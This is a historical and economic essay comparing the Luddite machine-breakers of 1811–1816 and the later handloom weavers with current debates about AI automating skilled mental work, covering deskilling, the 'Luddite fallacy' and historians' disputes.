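# The Luddite comparison: automating manual trades and automating skilled mental work

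## What people mean when they call someone a Luddite

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in organised raids between 1811 and 1816, mostly in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire. They signed their threats with the name of a leader, Ned Ludd, who probably never existed. The British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the movement collapsed. People now commonly call anyone who dislikes new technology a Luddite. Since the arrival of capable AI, they have applied the word to artists, programmers, students and at least one United States senator, sometimes as an insult and sometimes as praise.

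The NPR feature *Get with the times* (2026) quotes two people who use "Luddite" in different senses. David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, said on the business podcast All-In that AI destroying jobs was "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day." Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the rebellion and calls himself a Luddite, answered that "the real Luddites are anti-technology being used to exploit people". Friedberg means someone who holds a false belief about economics despite the evidence, while Merchant means a skilled worker who objects to the terms on which an employer brings in a machine. The two men could agree about the facts, since AI could add jobs overall while some employers use it to cut some workers' pay.

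### How the word changed

The Nottingham Review printed the story of Ludd in December 1811. He was supposedly an apprentice near Leicester who, about thirty years earlier, had taken a hammer to his stocking frame, a knitting machine, because his master expected too much of him. Nobody has found independent evidence for the story. Kevin Binfield, who edited an anthology of the Luddites' writings, told NPR that there was no actual leader, and that a mysterious one made a better threat.

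The machine breakers chose the name "Ludd", and framework knitters issued a declaration in 1812 "by order of King Ludd". It is less certain whether they also chose "Luddite". Binfield thinks they either called themselves Luddites or used the word as praise among themselves, and that the authorities then adopted it.

Merchant traces the pejorative use of "Luddite" to the prosecutions, when the Crown's lawyers presented the accused as misguided vandals, and he thinks business interests have found the label useful ever since. Merchant is partisan, but the word certainly became a charge for workers to deny. In a parliamentary debate in 1956, a Labour spokesman felt obliged to say that organised workers were "by no means wedded to a 'Luddite Philosophy'".

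The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, applied the word "Luddite" to intellectuals. In *The Two Cultures* (Snow, 1959), a public lecture at Cambridge, he complained that scientists and literary people no longer understood each other. He thought the literary side was guilty of something worse than ignorance of physics: "Intellectuals, in particular literary intellectuals, are natural Luddites."

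Snow made a moral argument that industry had brought food, health and literacy to people who had never had them, and was "the only hope of the poor". He said Ruskin, Morris, Thoreau and Lawrence had responded with little more than "screams of horror", while their educated class did very well out of the wealth. He was willing to respect a man who gave up industry for himself and accepted hunger, dead children and a shorter life as the result, but not anyone who would press that choice on others. The poor had made their own choice, he said, by leaving the land for the factories as fast as the factories could take them.

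Snow offered as evidence his grandfather, a maintenance foreman in a tramway depot, whose own grandfather had probably been an illiterate farm labourer. That family plainly gained from the industrial revolution. But a Yorkshire cropper (a craftsman who trimmed the nap from woollen cloth) in 1812 was comparing the mill with the skilled trade he already had, not with farm labour. Snow described "practical Luddites and intellectual ones" as haters of the same revolution and did not ask whether they had the same reasons.

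The intellectuals C. P. Snow called Luddites in 1959 had not lost jobs to machines. His charge has force because they were well fed and sneered at the industry that fed other people. It fits a novelist of that time who found factories ugly much better than it fits an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator. Whatever one thinks of her case, her living is at stake, as the croppers' was.

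According to Prospect's *Two Cultures?*, people also lampooned Snow's fiercest critic, the literary scholar F. R. Leavis, as a "Luddite" because he worried about what technological change would do to culture. In 1966 Leavis used the word, followed by a question mark, in the title of a lecture.

The best-known reply to Snow's lecture came on its twenty-fifth anniversary from the American novelist Thomas Pynchon. In *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?*, Pynchon (1984) argued that Snow had used the word as a polemical device to call opponents both reactionary and anti-capitalist. The stocking frame dated from 1589, so the machines that the first Luddites attacked had been putting people out of work for two centuries, and panic about novelty was unlikely to be the motive. Pynchon called the raids "open-eyed class war". He thought the Luddites resented the machines because each one concentrated capital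 in the hands of men who "did not work, only owned and hired", and because each could replace a definite number of people.

The age of the knitting frame is a strong argument against seeing the Midlands knitters as frightened technophobes. The argument is weaker for the croppers, because machines really were taking over their work. Pynchon also stretched the word "Luddite" to cover Gothic novels, science fiction and anything else with an impulse to "deny the machine". He doubted that computers would attract the hostility that knitting frames had, because writers "of all descriptions" were rushing to buy word processors.

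Economists have been called Luddites too. When Benjamin Friedman of Harvard wrote about technology and slow income growth, ITIF's *Grasping at Luddite Straws* (2013) said he had joined America's "neo-Luddite movement". ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, used the word much as Friedberg did later, to describe an error about productivity and jobs.

By the 2020s many people were claiming the name "Luddite". Nichols, in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, collects several of them. The writer Cory Doctorow called the equation of "Luddite" with technophobe "an historically insupportable libel". The artist Molly Crabapple, who helped to organise an open letter against AI illustration in 2023, said that bosses had concocted the stereotype. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I* that he had avoided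 the comparison as an "offensive, unproductive cheap shot" but now found it more relevant and more sympathetic than he had realised. A newsletter from the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) reports researchers' advice that educators resisting generative AI should build networks as the Luddites did.

Nearly all of these people work with their heads and so belong to the class that Snow accused. Some of them now fear for their own work, but others do not. Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?* (2026) reports that the young New Yorkers of the Luddite Club also embrace the label. They belong to a wave of students who are giving up smartphones, and nobody is automating their jobs. People therefore use the word about as loosely when they apply it to themselves as when they use it as an insult.

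### Displacement, augmentation and deskilling

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person was paid to do. What happens to that person afterwards is a separate question, which an invented example can illustrate. In an invented workshop, ten trained knitters each make 10 pairs of stockings a day and earn £20 a day. The owner pays £200 in wages for 100 pairs, or £2 a pair. Then he buys new frames that double what one person can make.

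If the shop can sell 200 pairs a day, the owner may keep all ten knitters at the old wage or a better one. Economists call this augmentation, meaning that the machine helps a worker who keeps the job. If he can still sell only 100 pairs, he needs only five knitters and the other five lose their jobs. This is displacement, a term that also covers lost hours and pay, so it would still apply if all ten stayed on half time at £10 a day.

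Now suppose the new frame is so simple that someone with a week's training can run it and will do so for £8. The owner can replace all ten knitters with ten newcomers, who make 200 pairs for £80, or 40p a pair. This is deskilling, a change in production that lets less trained, lower-paid workers do work that used to need a trained one. The owner still employs ten people, but all the original knitters have lost their livelihoods.

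Merchant's defence centres on deskilling. He told NPR that the workers hated the use of machines to justify lower prices, worse cloth and untrained hands more than they hated the machines themselves. He sees the same thing now. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he discusses his interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, and concludes that bosses use new technology as leverage to "deskill and destabilize workers". People with a grievance may be more likely to talk to a journalist who calls himself a Luddite, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often.

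The same machine can also affect people differently. Pynchon's word processor augmented the novelist's work but was a disaster for the typist who used to make the fair copy. *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* (Goedecke, 2026) lists typing pools among the trades that software has wiped out.

### The Luddite fallacy

When Friedberg speaks of a Luddite idea, he is alluding to what economists call the Luddite fallacy, the supposed error of thinking that machines reduce the total number of jobs. In the workshop that sells 100 pairs a day and has let five of its ten knitters go, wages per pair have fallen from £2 to £1. If competition makes the owner pass the saving on, his customers together spend £100 a day less on stockings. They spend it on bread or furniture instead, which pays five people £20 each, so there are still ten jobs. (This ignores the cost of the frames, which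 pays whoever builds them, and assumes that the whole £100 becomes wages.) Cheaper stockings may also sell in larger numbers, in which case some of the new jobs are in knitting.

For most of the twentieth century the majority of economists accepted some version of this, and the long record of employment rising alongside mechanisation supported them. But the argument holds only if customers' money continues to buy things that people make, and that condition is now in dispute. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in 2026 against predictions of an AI job apocalypse. Fortune (2026) contrasted its position with that of the economist Anton Korinek, who says that if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds "labor itself becomes optional for the economy." Nineteenth-century evidence can't settle whether he is right, because no earlier machine could have taken the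 baker's and furniture maker's jobs as well as the knitter's.

Even if the economists are right about the total, the five knitters may be no better off. The furniture maker has no particular reason to hire them. They may live in the wrong town or be too old to start again, and ten years of training in hosiery is no use to him. The fallacy, if it is one, applies only to the claim that machines destroy jobs in general, and the machine breakers of 1811 were mostly claiming that particular machines would destroy their own jobs. Calling them bad economists criticizes them for a claim they had little need to make.

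O'Connor (2026) argues in *مشكلة الذكاء الاصطناعي التي نخشاها ليست التي نواجهها* (roughly "The AI problem we fear is not the one we face"), a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, that the Luddites have left people with the wrong picture, of workers suddenly losing their jobs. In many other cases, the trade shrank because young people stopped entering it. Hillary Vipond's research on Victorian shoemaking found that entry to the hand trade collapsed when stitching machines arrived, but found no mass expulsion of the men already in it. A study of the United States from 1976 to 2018 found a similar pattern in routine jobs, which people left at ordinary rates outside recessions while fewer new people entered. O'Connor sees this pattern again in software, where firms are hiring fewer beginners while demand for experienced staff holds up. Layoff statistics and definitions of displacement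 as workers' losses both miss people who are never hired, and these people are also unlikely to break machines as the Luddites did.

### Manual trades and knowledge work

A manual trade is paid work whose skill lies mainly in handling materials, tools or machines. Knowledge work is paid work whose skill lies mainly in reasoning, writing, designing or deciding. Both definitions depend on the word "mainly", and many jobs are hard to classify. An illustrator decides what a picture should show but also needs a trained hand to draw it. A data-entry clerk works at a desk but may use less judgement than a cropper did when finishing cloth.

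The Luddites had served apprenticeships lasting years, so they do not fit the picture of unskilled labourers replaced by a machine. Many worked at home or in small shops where, according to Merchant, they organised their own day and could break off to go out to the garden. In skill and independence they were more like freelance programmers than like the workers in the mills that undercut them. The studies O'Connor cites draw the important line between routine and non-routine work rather than between manual and mental work, and routine jobs of both the manual and mental kind have declined in the same way.

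The line does follow social rank, though, and rank may affect whose losses people care about. Snow recalled that pure scientists at Cambridge took applied science for "an occupation for second-rate minds", and admitted that he had thought so too thirty years earlier, when he and his colleagues were proud that their research could have no practical use. Physicists who looked down on engineers for being too close to the workshop were unlikely to think better of weavers.

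### Four questions

Much of the disagreement over the comparison comes from people comparing different things: who was displaced, what the displaced workers objected to, what they did, or how others judged them.

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. He had not been displaced himself, but he feared for others, and a report from him and Democratic committee staff had warned that AI could eliminate 100 million American jobs. He objected to the speed of the change, wanted to "give democracy a chance to catch up", and proposed a law. Nichols records that a Washington Post editorial said a ban "would make the Luddites look good", and that Sanders felt he had to reply, "I am not a Luddite." He has almost nothing in common with a frame-breaker in what he had lost or in what he did about it.

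Other cases resemble the Luddites only in what people did. *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling* (Rinehart, 2026) begins with a petrol bomb thrown at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It also describes an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre and said someone fired thirteen shots at his house. Will Rinehart, a critic of the new anti-technology politics, denies in his headline that this is the Luddites' era. He has a point, since we can't tell from a petrol bomb whether the person who threw it had lost a trade or ever had one.

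## The Luddites of 1811 to 1816

The men who broke machines in 1811 had trades and were afraid of losing them. They worked in three separate textile industries, each with different machines and complaints. The Midlands knitters, who started the movement, least fit the usual picture of a Luddite as a craftsman smashing a new invention because it does his job.

All three industries were in trouble at the time. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and bad harvests had made food expensive. Exporters had lost American customers in a dispute over the Orders in Council, government decrees that restricted trade with France and its allies. Exports to America fell from £11 million in 1810 to £2 million in 1811, according to Rule's *The Labouring Classes in Early Industrial England, 1750-1850* (1986). According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the main outbreaks of machine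 breaking in England all came during slumps, which makes it hard to separate anger about machines from hunger.

### The Midlands: old frames and cheap stockings

Framework knitters, or stockingers, worked by hand on the stocking frame, a machine already two centuries old. Most of them rented the frame from a hosier, a merchant who supplied the yarn and sold the stockings. A hosier could therefore leave a knitter worse off without buying any new machine, by lowering the price he paid per pair, raising the frame rent or paying in goods instead of money.

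In 1811 the knitters also complained about what the hosiers were making and whom they were hiring. A trained knitter made a stocking in one piece, shaping it to the leg. On a wide frame, a worker could knit a broad flat sheet, from which stocking shapes were cut and sewn up. These "cut-ups" were much cheaper, but they were flimsy or lost their shape (Binfield, *Luddites and Luddism*, 2004). To make them, hosiers used "colts", people who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. The knitters believed that bad stockings would ruin the reputation of the whole trade.

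Griffin calls the wide frames new, while Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, denied that the Midlands raids were aimed at new machinery. The two disagree less than it seems, because a wide frame was an enlarged version of a machine the knitters used every day, and the knitters objected to what the hosiers did with it.

The knitters began by disabling frames. In February 1811 a group at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, broke into workshops and took out the jack wires, which a frame needs to run. According to Griffin, they left the wires in churches and would return them when the hosiers paid fair prices, hired apprenticed men and gave up cut-ups. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March a crowd of knitters complained in Nottingham market place until the magistrates dispersed them. That night some of them went to Arnold and smashed about sixty frames, all belonging to hosiers who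 had cut their prices.

A public meeting later that month condemned the damage and also resolved to restore the old rates, and after a few more attacks the summer was quiet. Trade got worse in the autumn. On 10 November a band attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. The defenders shot one man dead, but the others got in and destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, leaving the ordinary frames alone. By Rule's figures, the Luddites had made about 100 attacks and broken around 1,000 frames by February 1812. In the Luddite song *General Ludd's Triumph*, the General's wrath is "entirely confined to wide frames" and to those who cut the old prices.

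### Yorkshire: the croppers and the shearing frame

Woollen cloth comes off the loom with a rough surface. A cropper raised the loose fibres, called the nap, and cut them level with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. Clothiers could not sell good cloth without this finish, and croppers were few, skilled and hard to replace.

Two machines threatened the men who finished cloth, known in Wiltshire as shearmen. The gig mill raised the nap, and the shearing frame cut it by working the heavy shears mechanically. Rule reports that in Wiltshire a man and two boys with a gig mill could do in a much shorter time what had taken one man about 100 hours, and that the shearing frame cut shearing time to a quarter. If clothiers sold no more cloth than before, three in four shearmen would have no shearing work. The frames also needed less skill, though Binfield notes that the cloth they produced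 was not as good as hand-cropped cloth.

Around Huddersfield and Leeds, the Luddites targeted the machine itself, the shearing frame. From January 1812 they attacked workshops at night with blackened faces, carrying a large hammer called "Enoch" after Enoch Taylor, whose firm made both the frames and the hammers. By early April most of the frames outside the largest mills were gone, because the Luddites had smashed them or the owners had taken them out of use first.

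### Lancashire: looms, spinning and bread

In and around Manchester, crowds attacked steam-powered looms, which drove down the pay of hand weavers. The looms stood in large factories, where a few men with hammers could do little. The crowds often formed in food riots. In April 1812 a crowd that included spinners, carters and colliers rioted over food at Macclesfield. The next day some of them forced their way into a steam-powered factory at Edgley and broke the looms. At Daniel Burton's power-loom mill, the defenders fired on the attackers and killed several.

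Binfield has found documents that show Luddites defending the spinning trade as well, and he thinks the various motives in Lancashire are hard to tell apart.

### Ten years of petitions

Most of the machine breakers belonged to trades that had already spent years asking Parliament to enforce existing laws.

These laws were old. A statute of Edward VI's reign banned the gig mill, one from the reign of Philip and Mary limited how many looms a weaver could own, and Elizabeth's apprenticeship law required seven years' training. The framework knitters also had a 1663 charter from Charles II that let their Company search for bad work and take legal action against people who broke its rules. Binfield notes that the Company won a case as late as 1808 against a man who had set up shop without being a freeman of the trade.

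In the 1770s the knitters had sought a bill in Parliament to regulate wages and apprentices. When it failed, they wrecked the houses of Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them, and broke some 300 of his frames.

The croppers' campaign was longer. Shearmen in Wiltshire fought the gig mill in 1802 with strikes, arson and threatening letters, and the Yorkshire croppers sent them money. The two groups campaigned together from 1802 to 1806 to have the old woollen laws enforced, but Parliament suspended those laws year by year from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Rule writes that the croppers "went straight into direct action" when northern clothiers began to install shearing frames, because they had already lost the parliamentary campaign.

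The cotton weavers did no better. They raised a petition that supposedly carried 130,000 signatures, but a select committee of 1808 gave them nothing of substance. Soldiers broke up a mass meeting in Manchester and, by Griffin's account, shot two weavers dead. A strike won a 20 per cent pay rise, which soon disappeared. Ordinary bargaining was dangerous too, since an act of 1799 had forbidden trade unions, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*.

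Even after the first raids, the Midlands knitters' United Committee promoted another bill in Parliament in 1812, but it failed. In 1814 Parliament also repealed the apprenticeship clauses of Elizabeth's law, and the knitters broke frames again that year and in 1816.

The members who voted for repeal had reasonable arguments. Lawmakers in the 1550s could not have foreseen the woollen industry of 1809, and a ban on efficient machines would have kept cloth expensive. But Parliament removed the croppers' legal protection without giving them compensation or a minimum wage.

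### Letters from General Ludd

Employers often got a letter before a raid. Binfield's edition collects about 200 documents from the three regions, including threats, declarations, poems and songs, and they differ greatly by region.

The Nottinghamshire writers often imitated the legal language and official documents of their day, presenting themselves as the legitimate authority. In a declaration of January 1812, the framework knitters claimed that the charter of Charles II gave them the right to break frames that made fraudulent goods, whatever Parliament had enacted since. In *General Ludd's Triumph*, the offending frames are sentenced to die "by unanimous vote of the Trade".

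A Yorkshire leaflet from the same winter is closer to a call for revolution. Its author urged croppers, weavers and the public to take up arms and throw off the rule of "a Silly Old Man, and his Son more silly", meaning George III and the Prince Regent.

Binfield suggests that the charter may explain the difference. The knitters had a founding document that told them how a trade ought to be run, while the croppers had only a law against one machine, which Parliament had repealed. He admits that this would be hard to prove. Nottinghamshire's writers also became more violent as 1812 went on and the negotiations failed, so some of the difference may reflect how much hope people still had when they wrote.

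### Rawfolds Mill and the killing of William Horsfall

After breaking the frames in the small Yorkshire workshops, the Luddites turned to the big mills. On 9 April 1812 about 300 of them got into Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, near Wakefield, and destroyed the frames, shears, cloth and windows. They next attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds.

Cartwright was expecting an attack. He had been sleeping at the mill with four of his workmen and five soldiers, and had strengthened the doors. Late on Saturday 11 April some 150 men met a few miles away. They formed companies by weapon, some with muskets and pistols and others with axes and hammers, and marched to the mill. Shortly after midnight they broke the windows and opened fire, while the men with axes and hammers ran at the doors. The defenders shot back from cover and rang an alarm bell to bring the cavalry. The doors held, and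 after about twenty minutes the attackers ran short of ammunition and left, carrying the wounded who could be moved. The two they had to leave behind both died.

After the defeat, the croppers decided to kill the owners, because the remaining shearing frames were behind walls that a night raid could not break. Someone shot at Cartwright and missed. On 28 April four men ambushed and fatally wounded William Horsfall, a mill owner from Marsden, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. Horsfall had boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. Bands of men then went from house to house collecting guns, and the authorities heard reports of secret oaths and night drilling on the moors.

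The murder of the mill owner William Horsfall does not fit the song about General Ludd sparing the honest man's life. The Midlands Luddites largely limited themselves to attacking property, at least early on, but present-day writers can call the Luddites disciplined and discriminating only by leaving out Horsfall's murder.

### The hanging law, the army and the York trials

Breaking a stocking frame was already punishable by seven to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. In February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to make it a capital crime. The bill passed with a very large majority and became law on 20 March. Ministers thought they had tried everything else. Their opponents answered that the government had not, and that the winter had been fairly calm.

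Lord Byron, who had inherited an estate in Nottinghamshire, used his first speech in the House of Lords to oppose the bill. He said he had seen no "squalid wretchedness" in some of the most oppressed provinces of Turkey to match what he had found at home. He conceded that the violence was real, but blamed it on distress. He sarcastically called the workmen foolish for thinking that the upkeep of the industrious poor mattered more than enriching a few men through better machines. He also argued that the law would not work, because convicting a starving man under it would take "twelve butchers for a jury".

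He was partly right. No court seems to have hanged anyone under the act, because judges preferred older laws. Parliament let the death penalty for frame breaking lapse after two years, replaced it with transportation for life, and brought it back in 1817.

The army did more than the statute to suppress the Luddites. At the peak the government had over 12,000 troops in the disturbed districts, a larger force than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808.

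The government then held a special court at York in January 1813. The *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* for that session covers 64 people accused over the Yorkshire disturbances. On 6 January the court tried George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith, aged 22 and 23, for the murder of Horsfall. The trial took eleven hours, and they were hanged two days later. Fourteen more men were hanged on 16 January, some for the attack on Rawfolds and others for robbing houses. A fifteenth condemned man, John Lumb, received a reprieve.

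In all, 17 men were hanged. The judge, Baron Thomson, also sentenced six men convicted over unlawful oaths to seven years' transportation. Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013) names the six. The 14 men hanged on 16 January left 13 widows and 56 children, according to Executed Today's *14 Luddites at York*.

Some of these men were not textile workers. The first trial was for a burglary, and Luddite Bicentenary's *The trial of John Swallow, John Batley, Joseph Fisher & John Lumb* (2013) records that three of the four defendants were coal miners. The court at York was punishing a wave of disorder, but people have since remembered everyone it hanged as a Luddite.

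### What the neighbours thought

Hobsbawm claimed that there was "overwhelming sympathy" for machine breakers in all parts of the population. His best evidence is that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. A secret committee of town officials and leading hosiers offered £2,000 for information, but Griffin thinks the offer only made relations worse.

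Silence can also come from fear, and a small master who had read a letter from General Ludd had good reason to stay silent whatever he thought of the cause. But there are signs of real agreement. In 1803 a supporter of the new machines in the West Country admitted that many respectable people there still thought them bad for the general interest and especially for the poor. Hobsbawm's explanation is that most employers ran small businesses and disliked the new machines almost as much as the workers did, because the machines helped their biggest rivals.

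In Yorkshire, Benjamin Walker broke the silence by giving evidence against the three men who had joined him in the ambush on Horsfall. One of them, Mellor, told the authorities nothing in nearly three months in prison, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013), but spoke out against Walker at the end. The Leeds Mercury's *The execution of Luddites* describes two troops of cavalry in front of the gallows and infantry at the castle entrances, in case anyone tried a rescue. Nobody did, and the crowd was larger than usual at York but quite orderly.

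William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the day, sympathized with the workers but defended machinery. In a public letter to the Luddites in 1816, he wrote that there could be no "solid opposition" to it. He argued that employers would spend the wages they saved on other work, which is the reasoning behind the term "Luddite fallacy." By 1831 he had changed his mind about threshing machines.

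Later middle-class readers got their picture of the Luddites largely from Charlotte Brontë's novel *Shirley* (1849), whose mill attack she modelled on the one at Rawfolds. Rule calls that picture a distortion. Yet Roberts points out in *E.P. Thompson, Shirley, and the Antinomian Tradition in West Riding Luddism* that Brontë and E. P. Thompson, the Luddites' great defender, both linked the Yorkshire Luddites to the Antinomians, radical Christians who thought that God's elect were not bound by the moral law.

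### What the historians disagree about

Early in the twentieth century, the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond defended the Luddites against the charge of blind stupidity by separating them from respectable trade unionists. In their account, one group of workers petitioned while another, rougher group broke frames, and the talk of revolution came mostly from government spies, who had strong reasons to invent it.

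Hobsbawm saw machine breaking as a bargaining tactic, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so a strike was hard to organise and easy for a hungry neighbour to break. Smashing a frame was certain to stop work on it, and it cost the hosier money because he owned the frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham wrote that knitters could withdraw their labour from a firm whose men owned their own frames, but that breaking frames was perhaps the most effectual method against firms that rented them out. If Hobsbawm is right, the nearest modern equivalent of a Nottinghamshire raid is a strike.

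Hobsbawm's argument fits the Midlands very well. It fits the croppers less well, because they wanted the shearing frame gone and would hardly have welcomed it even at a better rate of pay. Hobsbawm put attacks on labour-saving machines in a separate class. He argued that they were rarer than people suppose and that the workers' real aim was to protect their jobs and standard of living.

Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the best-known book on the subject, makes two larger claims. The first is that Luddism came at the moment when the state repealed the old protective laws and forced free-market economics on working people. The failed petitions and the repeal of 1809 support this claim, and few historians would now leave them out. The second is that by May 1812 the movement in Lancashire and Yorkshire had largely turned into a revolutionary conspiracy with roots in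 the underground politics of the 1790s.

Historians dispute the second claim, and much of it depends on informers. In an 1812 statement on the Marxists Internet Archive's page *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, one informer said he had heard that the Luddites had "twisted in", or sworn, 450 men at Holmfirth and 7,000 or 8,000 in Leeds. Leeds had about 60,000 people, so his figure would mean that roughly half the town's grown men had taken a secret oath. Thompson replied to the Hammonds that historians cannot dismiss a report merely because a spy wrote it, and that twenty years of war, hunger and useless petitions would make a plot likely enough. That is fair, but it shows only that a plot was possible. Thompson also relied on Peel (1968), the reissue of a Victorian history by Frank Peel, who had talked to participants and old inhabitants around Huddersfield. He found Peel generally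 accurate wherever he could check him.

Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), distrusted the oral tradition and thought the movement was local and fragmented, with no central body and no plan for revolution. In his view, its members cared more about low wages than machinery, and were victims of economic circumstances rather than political actors. He also argued that workers turned to violence where they had no trade union to act for them. Adrian Randall disputed this, pointing out that the Wiltshire shearmen had one of the strongest unions in the country and still burned mills in 1802.

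Thompson also suspected that the same leaders ran both the frame breaking and the petitions in Nottingham, because petitioning replaced frame breaking so quickly in early 1812. But 2,000 soldiers had just arrived in the town, which would have encouraged a switch to petitioning even if the leaders were different.

Binfield takes a position between these. He treats the Luddites as part of the history of trade unions and class consciousness, as Thompson did, but does not think machinery was the main cause of their anger. He points out that the raids ended with the withdrawal of the Orders in Council, cheaper food, some wage concessions, and repression. But these happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them ended the raids. The hangings at York could have done so even if hatred of machines had been the only cause.

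In his most quoted sentence, Thompson said he wanted to rescue the stockinger and the Luddite cropper from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He granted that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking, but he objected to making later events the only test of whether they were right. This directly challenges arguments like C. P. Snow's, in which the health and literacy of later generations settle the question, even though those gains came too late to help a cropper in 1812.

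### Women, boys and colts

The Luddites were also defending a closed shop against people with fewer choices than themselves, namely women, the young, and adults who had never had the chance of an apprenticeship. Griffin writes that the wide frames let hosiers replace men with cheaper female labour, and that by late 1811 the Luddites were breaking some ordinary frames because women were working them. These attacks threatened the women's earnings. Letter writers also complained to Lancashire mill owners about women, and in the 1770s knitters had complained about a "constant influx" of boys and girls.

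The usual reply is that the hosiers hired women and colts (workers who had not served a full apprenticeship) because they could pay them less, and that the Luddites were attacking low pay. The record partly supports this, since the Luddites also attacked the frames of hosiers who underpaid trained men. But the hosiers were also breaking the law, which required a seven-year apprenticeship, and a knitter who had served one had earned his place in the trade.

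But the knitters asked for apprenticed men on the frames, not for hosiers to pay women and colts the full price. Hobsbawm, who was on the workers' side, described the general aim of such movements as control of the labour market. One of his examples was the London silk weavers who rioted in 1736 against immigrants working below the rate. A trade that keeps its wages up by limiting entry does so partly at the expense of the people it excludes. The Luddites' defenders are right that employers used women and colts to cut pay, but the Luddites' remedy was to shut those workers out, as their critics say.

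Parliament still supported such barriers in medicine. In 1815, the year after it repealed the apprenticeship clauses for most trades, it required apothecaries, who dispensed medicines and treated the sick, to serve a five-year apprenticeship and pass an examination. Apothecaries were a more serious case, because a bad one could kill a patient. But the knitters had made the same kind of argument, that untrained people were selling bad work to buyers who could not judge it, and Parliament did not accept it.

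## Handloom weavers and machine builders, 1800 to 1852

The Luddites feared that machines would ruin them. Records of the cotton trade show how far that fear came true for handloom weavers, who wove cotton by hand in their cottages. Statisticians and parliamentary committees counted these weavers and recorded their earnings and what the money would buy. Some of the crowds that attacked power looms around Manchester in 1812 were defending the weavers' pay.

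### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Handloom weavers owed their best years to mechanized spinning. From the 1780s, factories made yarn cheap and plentiful, but nobody yet had a commercially workable power loom, so merchants competed for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start. Many people who had lost their spinning work took it up, and attacks on spinning machines stopped after the riots of 1779.

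The economic historian Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, sets the number of weavers beside the number of machines:

| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | none | none | 37,000 |
| 1792 | none | none | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
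| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 249,627 | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

In 1768 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have at that ratio, or about a third more than a labourer.

Handloom weavers' pay then collapsed. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) uses a wage series in which a handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and only 12 in 1833.

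Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came before most power looms were installed. By 1820 their money wages had fallen by more than half, but power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Overcrowding in the trade probably caused much of the fall, since there were 56,000 more weavers in 1820 than in 1806 and little other work for them in Lancashire. The crowds who attacked power looms in 1812 were right about the threat the machines would become, but power looms then wove only about one yard of cloth in a hundred and can't have been the main reason the weavers were hungry that year.

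It is also hard to see what the weavers should have done instead. In 1820 the cotton factories had about 11,000 weaving jobs, against 240,000 handloom weavers, and employers preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. The historian David Landes blamed the weavers' slowness to leave on obstinacy, saying they would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. Duncan Bythell, who wrote the standard history of the trade, stressed that factory work of all kinds expanded greatly only from the 1820s. Each explanation may be true of some weavers, but there were too few factory weaving jobs in 1820 for obstinacy to explain why most of them stayed.

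The number of handloom weavers fell by four-fifths between 1832 and 1850, too fast for retirement and death alone to explain. Victorian shoemakers, whose trade shrank mainly because young people stopped entering it, had an easier time.

### High wages and the power loom

Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity helped bring about the machine that replaced them. William Horrocks of Stockport patented an improved power loom in 1802. It made about 35 picks a minute, a pick being one pass of the shuttle across the cloth, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. But a factory owner could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to mind it for less than a hand weaver earned. A second invention, the dressing machine, prepared the yarn in advance, so one woman with an assistant could mind two looms.

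Allen works out the cost of a standard 29-yard piece of cotton for printing. When weavers' wages were high, it sold for about 300 pence, and a power loom with a dressing machine could undercut the hand weaver at 33 picks a minute. If weavers had still earned only 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, the piece would have sold for 245 pence, and the machine would have needed about 70 picks a minute to undercut them. Power looms did not reach that speed until about 1820.

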